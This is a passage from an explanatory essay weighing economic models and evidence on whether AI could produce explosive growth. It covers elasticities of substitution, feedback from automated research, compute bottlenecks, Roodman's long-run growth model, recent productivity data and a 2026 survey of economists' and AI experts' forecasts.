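This reply is right about what the growth record can show. Computers' share of business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000. If everything they did then had become infinitely cheap, output would have risen by about 2% at a σ of 0.3 and by 7% at GATE's 0.61. Spread over 25 years, the difference is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, which would be very hard to detect. The record is evidence against a σ of 1 or higher, but GATE predicts almost the same unremarkable growth as Jones and Tonetti do.

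The later fall in computers' income share, to 3.0%, is better evidence that σ is below 1, but a low σ by itself would have caused a much larger fall. If computing had become, say, a thousand times more abundant relative to total output since 2000, and computers still did the same tasks as then, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced their share practically to zero. Under the same assumptions, a fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply a σ of about 0.95.

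Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 could still be right, because computers have kept taking over new tasks, and each new task raises computers' share again. Inferring σ from that share therefore requires knowing how many tasks computers took over. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti got that number from ChatGPT. The computing record is thus much better evidence that weak links exist than it is for any particular estimate of their strength.

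### A delay or a ceiling

Aghion and colleagues find that when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, growth explodes only if machines take over every task. No human tasks would then remain to hold back output, so σ would affect only how long it takes for growth to explode.

The wait depends on how fast automation spreads. In the labor-only economy, with workers free to move, output grows tenfold once machines do about 80% of tasks if σ is 0.3, or about 60% if σ is 0.61. The next table shows how long automation takes to reach those shares from zero at two speeds. The first is Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the past rate, 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The second is GATE's schedule, which adds about 7.5 percentage points to the automated share each year when effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

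| Speed of automation | Years to tenfold output, σ = 0.3 | Years to tenfold output, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | 95 | 53 |
| 7.5 percentage points a year | 11 | 8 |

At the historical speed of automation, the lower σ delays tenfold output by 42 years, but at GATE's speed the delay is less than three years. Speed matters more than σ in this example, since switching to GATE's speed at a σ of 0.3 brings tenfold output forward by 84 years. Bayesian Investor argues instead that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from σ rather than the rate of automation. Someone who expects rapid automation can accept Jones and Tonetti's σ and still forecast very fast growth.

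Output can hit a ceiling if people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and never do the other 5%. With a fixed allocation of workers and a σ of 0.3, their formula limits output to 3.6 times its original level.

That ceiling is much higher if everyone can move into the remaining 5% of tasks. In the labor-only economy, it is 72 times the original output, enough for about 16 years of growth at 30% a year. Explosive growth could therefore last a long time despite a permanent weak link, provided that machines take over the other tasks quickly enough and people can learn the ones that remain.

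The tasks that stay human may also not be essential. Bayesian Investor allows that people might keep caring for dementia patients or playing professional sports, but doubts that growth needs either. Restrepo makes a similar distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential, so their model can't show what happens if the rest of the economy can grow without the last human jobs.

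## Whether automated research speeds up its own progress

How soon machines take over the remaining tasks depends on research, and AI now does part of that research. Better AI could speed up the research that improves AI, so progress might accelerate without more human effort. But ideas get harder to find, which slows progress.

Tom Davidson, a takeoff modeler, and co-authors including the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek model this contest across several linked kinds of research. These are software, hardware and general technology, which means everything else that raises productivity. A better chip can run more automated researchers, who can then work on algorithms, the next chip or batteries.

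### Two feedback loops

In the technological loop, better algorithms and chips make automated researchers more plentiful, and those researchers improve both further. The economic loop resembles Jones and Tonetti's flywheel, in which extra output pays for more research. When the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, by which Davidson and colleagues mean that it keeps accelerating.

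A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Let f be the share of tasks that machines do in a sector, and let r be the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research on it rises by 1%. With a fixed number of people and no weak links, growth keeps accelerating if

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + 1.5 × f_G × r_G + f_P > 1,

where S is software, H is hardware, G is general technology and P is the production of ordinary goods and services. Each term is a route by which 1% more AI labor leads to still more AI labor. The first two terms are the technological loop, since better algorithms and chips let the same spending support more AI workers. The other two are the economic loop, in which higher output buys more chips. The 1.5 is there because higher output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output again.

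Davidson's 2023 report put r at about 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware, and Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 0.32 for the whole economy. If machines do the same share of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.7 times that share, and growth keeps accelerating once the share passes 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, gives the same 13% threshold.

Hardware contributes 5 of the 7.7, and that number comes from decades in which chips improved very fast. The threshold would be 19% if future hardware research were half as productive, and 37% if chips stopped improving.

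### A singularity within six years

In the paper's simulation, which is calibrated to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The simplified condition gives the following for that case:

| Sector | Share of tasks automated | Strength of the loop at full automation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
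| General research | 5% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Production | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.57 |

With a return of 1.25, software narrowly clears the threshold by itself here. An estimate from computer chess puts that return at 0.83, in which case software alone would fall short, and the 5% automation elsewhere would lift the total to 1.15.

Within six years, the simulation reaches a singularity, a date at which technology becomes infinite in the equations. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modelers typically believe their equations will stop describing reality before that date.

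The six-year figure also depends on the automation that the simulation assumes. The result does not predict when AI will be able to do all software research. The date would change if recent trends in AI progress slowed, or if the returns to research turned out lower than in the past.

The 13% threshold also depends on assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between tasks, which removes the weak links. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI. Weak links would make AI-driven growth trail off, an effect they call endogenous dampening. But they argue that machines may take over new tasks fast enough to offset it, in which case bottlenecks don't overturn the simulated result. Their dispute with Jones and Tonetti is therefore largely about how fast machines take over new tasks.

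### Weak links in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how strong the dampening could be. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, though they wrote the 2019 paper on AI and growth together with Aghion.) He takes a laboratory with a fixed budget and asks how much faster it would make progress with better AI. If machines account for a share s of research spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

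(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

This is the formula for an economy whose displaced workers can all move to the remaining tasks. Here the laboratory moves its money instead.

Machines and other non-labor inputs make up about a third of research spending. With a σ of 0.5, infinitely good machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators, which smarter software does not replace. If AI does only half of the machine work, infinitely intelligent AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

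The gains are much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. No matter how good AI is, it has to do at least a little over half of current human research tasks to make progress ten times as fast. If it does 80% of them, it only needs to be about ten times as productive as today's research machines. Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI does matters more than how well it does a few of them.

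A σ of 0.5 for research has some empirical support. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the equivalent number for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was about 0.5. But they compared teams of people, so their estimate describes how a weak colleague holds back a strong one, and applying it to people and machines assumes that the two combine in a similar way. Another relevant example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It greatly improved that one important task, but drug design as a whole did not speed up very much.

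Jones's formula takes the quality of AI as given, so it leaves out the feedback from faster research to better AI. His results are therefore compatible with accelerating progress, but they limit how it could happen. If the set of automated tasks stayed fixed, research in his example could never run more than 2.25 times as fast, and it would eventually slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Only continued automation could sustain the feedback, which is also what Davidson and colleagues find.

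He expects superhuman AI to speed up some fields much more than others. Progress in pure mathematics or software design could become enormously faster because nearly all the work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics also need experiments, so he expects a smaller speedup there.

### Do AI researchers need more chips?

AI research is software design, but it also involves experiments. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, which takes computing power. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people use today, most of the automated researchers might have little to do.

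Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They examined how computing per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Two versions of the estimate gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee. An elasticity of 2.6 means that labs can easily substitute labor for computing, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The other version assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though computing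 has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

Under the first answer, an explosion in software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, is plausible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Under the second, it requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. If that were true, an unchanging group of human researchers could have set off an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

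The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The first estimate rests on somewhat better data, but it ignores the growing size of the models, and the results suggest that size matters.

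If experiments are essential, the supply of chips limits software progress. Acceleration would still be possible in the network of Davidson and colleagues, because hardware research and higher output both increase the supply of computing. But software progress would then depend on factories and power plants, which take years to build.

### How fast is fast enough?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts numbers on how fast automation would have to be. Tadepalli separates two ways in which AI improves. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing. With chips and staff held fixed, a lasting acceleration requires both

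efficiency growth / research growth > 1

and

rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × research growth) > 1.

Efficiency gains can't make up for a lack of capability gains, because the tasks left to people would come to limit the pace of research. Capability gains aren't enough on their own either, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks, leaving less computing for each.

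Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the efficiency ratio and 3.45 for the capability ratio, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition only barely does. When the inputs vary across the published range, both hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect how far the published estimates disagree. They disagree most about efficiency. In one estimate, algorithms become 3.2 times as efficient every year, while in another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, they become about 9% more efficient every year.

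The capability ratio is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that AI completes in 50% of attempts. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and in Tadepalli's calibration each doubling removes 60% of the work that only people can do. At that pace, that work would shrink by 92% a year. This seems too fast. METR's tasks go up to about 16 hours, while many research projects take months, and the calculation assumes that longer tasks follow the same pattern.

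The model also leaves out experiments. It uses computing power only to run the automated researchers, so the result doesn't address the objection that Whitfill and Wu tested.

### The time each loop takes

Equations like those of Davidson and colleagues treat improvement as continuous, as though each discovery immediately made automated researchers better. In practice, a lab has to train the next model first. Ord calls the length of one cycle of research and training the generation time, and proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

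The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the favorable case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling could take less than, say, three months, computer speed would eventually grow 16-fold each year and never become infinite.

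Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. He describes a plausible path in which growth accelerates as AI replaces people in the loop, levels off at a much faster rate, then slows as AI approaches some limit.

This is a good reason to distrust the final months of any simulated singularity, but a weaker objection to the years before, when equations with and without a minimum loop time can give similar results. Ord also points out that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether a process will end in a singularity. The same limitation applies to Tadepalli's ratios.

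### Evidence from the labs

AI already speeds up AI research somewhat. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI development had doubled in speed within a year, which is a more useful number here than the share of code Claude writes.

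A single doubling fits both sides' expectations. Jones's formula allows slightly more than one doubling even if AI never takes over another research task. A self-sustaining loop would produce further doublings that did not depend on hiring more people or buying more chips, and one year's estimate can't show whether this is happening.

In a July note, Whitfill and a colleague at METR (2026) reviewed the possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and the computing needed to train and run models. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they ask AI companies to publish more of the data that would help measure this.

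### Why fast AI progress need not mean fast GDP growth

Suppose automated research does speed up its own progress, and AI improves extremely fast. Research and development makes up only about 3% of the economy, so doing it for free would save little. Nearly all of the benefit would have to come from the discoveries.

Those run into diminishing returns. The table combines Benjamin Jones's formula, with σ set to 0.5, and Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for the returns to research. Its results assume that AI is infinitely good at every research task it can do, in every field.

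| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Research effort | Eventual productivity | Extra growth if the gain takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 points a year |
| 25% | 4 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 points a year |
| 50% | 9 times | 2 times | 3.6 points a year |
| 90% | 225 times | 5.7 times | 9.1 points a year |

So even if AI became infinitely capable at half of what researchers do, productivity would only double. The table leaves out the extra research a richer economy could fund, which would raise these numbers, and delays in turning discoveries into products.

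The other omission is what Jones calls a double bottleneck. Weak links slow each field of research, and the slowest fields hold back the whole economy. If the doubling in the third row reached only half of the economy, total productivity would rise by about 38% (again with a σ of 0.5), adding 1.6 points a year instead of 3.6. AI research is unusual in needing no patients, test sites or building permits, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly medicine or construction would improve.

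Measures of AI progress can also rise without limit while the work improves only a little. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If mistakes fall from one in a hundred tasks to one in ten thousand, that time becomes a hundred times as long, but the share of tasks done correctly rises only from 99% to 99.99%. This gain in accuracy might be worth a great deal to a hospital that could then stop checking every result, and almost nothing to a firm satisfied with 99%.

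GDP would grow much faster if an explosion in software also produced AI that could take over physical work, for instance by controlling cheap robots. But someone would still have to build the robots, which takes longer than copying a program.

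## What the long record of steady growth shows

Many economists expect growth to continue at its ordinary pace, whatever the equations imply about automated research, because it has done so for so long. Jones notes that income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, which has made Americans nearly 20 times richer. The country adopted electricity, cars and computers in that time, but none of them changed the growth rate for long.

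### Inventions that kept the trend going

Growth stayed near 2% as electricity, cars, and computers spread. If each had added a percentage point on top of the growth the economy already had, growth would have reached 5%. Economists often infer that the 2% itself comes from great inventions, with each new one replacing the last as its gains run out. AI may be the next of these inventions, in which case its main effect will be to keep growth from slowing.

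New technologies also spread slowly. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart, 2024) recounts that electricity came into use in the 1890s, overtook steam around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s. Wheat Belt farmers began using tractors in the 1920s, but Corn Belt farmers took another 20 years. Computers followed a similar pattern. Intel introduced the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow could still joke that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up only around 1995, and the boost had faded by about 2005.

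Slow adoption lowers peak growth as well as delaying it. If a technology eventually doubles output, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth when firms adopt it over ten years, but only 1.4 when they take fifty. Rinehart expects to live to see AGI but doubts that growth will be explosive, because such growth would require data centers to get permits and businesses to switch to new methods immediately.

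Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the review of explosive growth with Erdil, answers both arguments in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Apart from farm machinery, earlier inventions each automated only a small part of the economy's work, so the 150-year record contains no precedent for a technology that could replace most labor. Besiroglu also expects AI to spread faster than computers did, because much of the infrastructure it needs already exists.

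The first reply is convincing, but it applies only if AI becomes able to replace most workers. The second is weaker, because hospitals and factories still have to reorganize their work even when the infrastructure already exists. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth for a decade or two, but it is much weaker evidence about growth after that.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

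Over a longer period, growth has accelerated. By Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred more to reach 3%.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to this history. His data run from $1.6 billion of world output in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The model is roughly

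growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ covers depreciation. If B were zero, growth would be steady apart from the shocks. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth from reinvestment by nearly half. The next doubling then takes about two-thirds as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

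*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plainer account of the work, illustrates why growth might behave this way. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills alone would double output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold, to 36. Technology makes growth accelerate in this example because everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a shovel.

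The model fits well. When Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the model is extended into the future, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of another explosion in growth. Growth could also undermine itself. In one simulation, he added natural resources that the economy uses up, and output took off and then collapsed to zero.

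The ancient data are partly guesswork. Roodman assumes subsistence income for 10,000 BCE, and for most dates before 1500 he fills gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. But errors in the oldest figures matter little. Cutting those figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, moves the median date only from 2047 to 2050.

A more serious limitation is that until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so growth in output was mostly growth in population. When Roodman fits the same model to income per person, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. The good fit is therefore mainly evidence about how total output grew while population grew with it. It is much weaker evidence about living standards, which the 2% record measures.

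### Why the curve fails after 1960

To see whether particular periods broke with the past, Roodman refitted the model for each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. Since 1960, output has been low relative to the predictions. As a result, the median projected year of infinite output moved from 2031, using data up to 2000, to 2047, using data up to 2019.

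The most likely reason is that more output stopped leading to more people. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. An earlier extrapolation failed in the same way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and projected that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They apparently chose the date as a joke, and it passed last month.

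Semi-endogenous theory, in which ideas get harder to find, accounts for both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Growth sped up as long as more output led to more people, and more people to more ideas. Once that loop broke, growth depended on how fast the number of researchers rose. Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models of this kind do not predict any acceleration after 1880.

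Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, sustaining even 1% yearly growth in ideas takes 84 times as much research effort after 150 years as at the start. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so a rising share of people had to go into research to keep the effort growing, and that share can't rise forever.

If this explanation is right, growth stayed near 2% partly by coincidence, because slower population growth pulled it down about as much as more research per person held it up. Growth could speed up or slow down if the supply of researchers changes, which is why Davidson finds both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century. The trend is still a good guide to the next few years, because the number of human researchers changes slowly.

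Economists who reject this theory have no equally simple replacement. Roodman shows that standard growth models produce steady growth only when the modeler assumes that some input, usually technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Solow made this assumption in the 1950s to explain growth that had already been steady for decades. His model describes the trend well, but it can't show whether the trend will continue.

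### Choosing a reference class

Someone who knew nothing about AI could still estimate the chance that growth will leave its trend by 2100. The estimate would depend on which past cases seemed similar.

| Similar cases | Record | Implied chance of a break by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of US growth | No lasting break in 150 years | 33%, up or down |
| Great accelerations of the world economy | Two in 10,000 years | 1.5%, upward |
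| World output as one accelerating process | Roodman's model | Nearly 100%, upward |

The first row uses the rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet. After n years without a break, the chance of one in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). A break could also be a slowdown or a rise to 3%, so the chance of explosive growth is much lower than 33%.

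In the second row, farming and industry are separate jumps from one steady growth rate to another. Robin Hanson modeled history this way in a paper that Roodman discusses, and suggested that output might double within days in the next phase.

Counting inventions instead of years doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how many past inventions count as similar cases. If electricity, cars and computers are the only ones, the same formula gives the next great invention a 20% chance of breaking the trend. If there are 50, the chance is 2%. Most of the disagreement is then about whether AI belongs on the list, which depends on what AI will be able to do.

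The lack of any precedent for explosive growth is some evidence against it, but not proof that it can't happen. An economist in 1700 could have dismissed 3% growth because the world had never seen it, and would have been wrong, though the same argument would have worked in almost every earlier century. The economist Matt Clancy, whom Rinehart quotes, points out that a decade of 20% growth would produce about 90 years of progress. He thinks economists should trust their models less the further they take them from the conditions they were built for. That is a good reason to doubt any precise forecast of 30% growth, but it doesn't justify confidence in 2%, because a model built for the twentieth century would be just as unreliable in an economy where machines could do all the work.

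### Habits on both sides

Besiroglu told the podcast Hear This Idea that economists have too strong an "immune system" against claims about technology. He says they have been right to dismiss such claims 99.9% of the time and now dismiss AI out of habit. He also thinks they treat the growth of the last 50 years almost as a physical law because that period has the best data. In his view, they avoid numerical predictions and rely on their own opinions about AI when they should ask the people building it.

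Some evidence supports the charge about recent data. Davidson cites a survey in which every growth expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. The organizers had largely chosen the experts' reference class for them by showing them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and asking a warm-up question about recent US growth, without mentioning the earlier acceleration or advanced AI.

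The complaint that economists avoid numerical predictions is out of date. Acemoglu, Jones and Tonetti, and Korinek have all published numbers, some of them very high. Some economists also take the long view of growth. Oded Galor helped develop a theory covering both the long stagnation before industrialization and the growth after it, and his *The Third Great Transition* (2026) describes a shift from human-bound to autonomous, AI-driven innovation.

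Economists also have good reason to prefer models that fit past data, because there are few other ways to check them. Without that check, a model can produce a forecast like GATE's default of 23% growth in 2027.

Takeoff modelers are also a self-selected group, because people who expect little from AI rarely spend years modeling how it could transform the economy. Most of the models therefore come from people who already took the idea seriously. Funding may reinforce this. Roodman and Davidson both worked at Open Philanthropy, which was already funding work on AI safety. In his 2021 report, Davidson examined whether economics gave strong reasons to reject a colleague's estimate that transformative AI was about 80% likely by 2100. That was a fair question, but a skeptic would probably have started with a different one.

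Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how people read history. They add that the belief that it will can be self-reinforcing, since anyone convinced that powerful AI is coming has a reason to build it first. They also describe a forerunner of today's extrapolations, in which the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict in 1909 that technological progress would go to infinity by 2025. Failed predictions like this one don't refute the feedback between output and ideas, but they are a reason to put less trust in new predicted dates.

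Besiroglu's own numbers show how imprecise such estimates can be. In the interview, he puts the chance of explosive growth at about 75% if AI can replace most workers, and at close to 80% overall. Both figures can be right only if explosive growth is more likely without such AI than with it. Both are also well above the "about as likely as not" in his paper with Erdil.

### What happened from 2023 to 2026

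The rival priors implied different growth rates for the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If the US trend continued, income per person would keep growing by about 2% a year. On the simple curve behind Roodman's model, the growth rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until 2047. That curve implies that world output would grow by about 7.5% in 2023 and 8.6% in 2026, but actual growth has been closer to 3%.

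This is strong evidence against extending the curve, but not against every takeoff model. In Davidson's 2023 simulations, growth is still about 3% ten years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, and the median date for AI reaching that point was 2043. Those simulations and Acemoglu both predicted ordinary growth in 2026, so the data can't yet distinguish between them.

US productivity, or output per hour, has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that it also rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

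Productivity growth over shorter periods can give very different impressions. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated growth of 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Revisions to the data also affect the averages. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked, which helped raise average annual growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That 0.2-point increase is twice the 0.1 points that Goldman Sachs expected AI to add in 2027.

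AI probably explains little of the improvement so far. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the improvement mostly predates the spread of generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

AI is already affecting GDP through spending. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes almost all the growth in investment to AI. But building a data center adds to GDP even if using it makes no one more productive, so a spending boom is poor evidence for either side's forecast.

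The clearest hint of a productivity effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 7% of total output, about four times the average per worker. If AI caused all 6 points of the acceleration, it added about 0.4 points to productivity growth across the economy. The true figure is probably lower, because the sector includes data centers, where new equipment raises output per worker even if nobody works differently.

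## Whether the forecasts answer the same question

Recent growth data can't yet settle the dispute, and some of the forecasts may not conflict. Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18% growth, for example, is conditional on AI being able to do all work, whereas an unconditional forecast also allows for the chance that such AI never arrives.

Suppose an economist gives such AI a 14% chance, and expects growth of 30% a year if it arrives and about 2% otherwise. The economist's mean forecast is

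14% × 30 + 86% × 2 ≈ 5.9%,

nearly four points above 2%. The median, which growth is equally likely to be above or below, hardly moves, because most of the probability is still on ordinary growth. If ordinary growth has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the median rises only to about 2.3%. This economist could publish a forecast of 2.3% and still accept every equation in a takeoff model.

Korinek has published both kinds of figure. In 2023, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that generative AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive. Cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, so this would raise overall productivity by 18% over ten years. Korinek and Suh published the figure of 18% a year in 2024.

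The 2023 estimate is one of 14 that Cunningham collected. Two of them, by Korinek and Suh and by Epoch AI, assume that AI takes over all work, and Cunningham lists them at 18% and 30% a year. The other 12 mostly estimate how much something like today's AI would add to growth, and they range from 0.07 to 2.8 percentage points a year. Some of these are also conditional. For example, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, then calculated the effect on GDP. Cunningham concluded that the forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, and much less about economic questions such as how fast firms will adopt it.

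The list is consistent with that conclusion but can't prove it. The forecasters chose which kind of AI to study, so their papers don't show what the cautious forecasters would predict for AI that could do everything.

### A survey that asked both questions

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people both questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. Two of the coauthors, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, have worked on models of explosive growth.

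Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional by the end of 2030. The descriptions cover AI's abilities, not how widely people use AI.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes, but more slowly than most people.
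- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Cars can drive themselves anywhere a person could drive.
- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer can outperform AI. It can finish years of research in months or days, and run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home and do the full range of factory work.

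Each respondent estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each description as the best match for 2030. They also forecast US growth overall and under each scenario. The probabilities in the table are averages, and the growth rates are medians.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
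| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–2049, if rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

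The economists forecast 2.5% growth, about half a percentage point above most government and private forecasts for the next few years. Under rapid progress, they forecast 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, which is still below the 4.1% the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The economy in 2050 would then be 25% larger than in their overall forecast.

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In the rapid-progress scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. AI experts disagreed with each other more than economists did, and a quarter of them expected growth of at least 10% in this scenario. One economist gave −100% as the 10th percentile for 2050, to represent a catastrophe, and 20% growth as the best case.

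### How much of the gap the condition explains

When asked about very advanced AI, economists forecast 3.5% growth. If they and takeoff modelers differed only in which question they answered, the economists should have forecast something like 18% or 30%.

The economists' own numbers show what it would take to get from their forecast to 30%. For the late 2040s, their median forecasts are 2.0% growth after slow progress and 2.8% after moderate progress. Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives the following averages:

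| | Rapid progress brings 3.5% growth | Rapid progress brings 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress has a 14% chance | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Rapid progress is certain | 3.5% | 30% |

If these economists became certain of rapid AI progress, their growth forecast would rise by only about one percentage point. If they instead came to believe that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, but thought it no more likely than before, the forecast would rise by less than four points. They would have to change both beliefs to forecast 30%.

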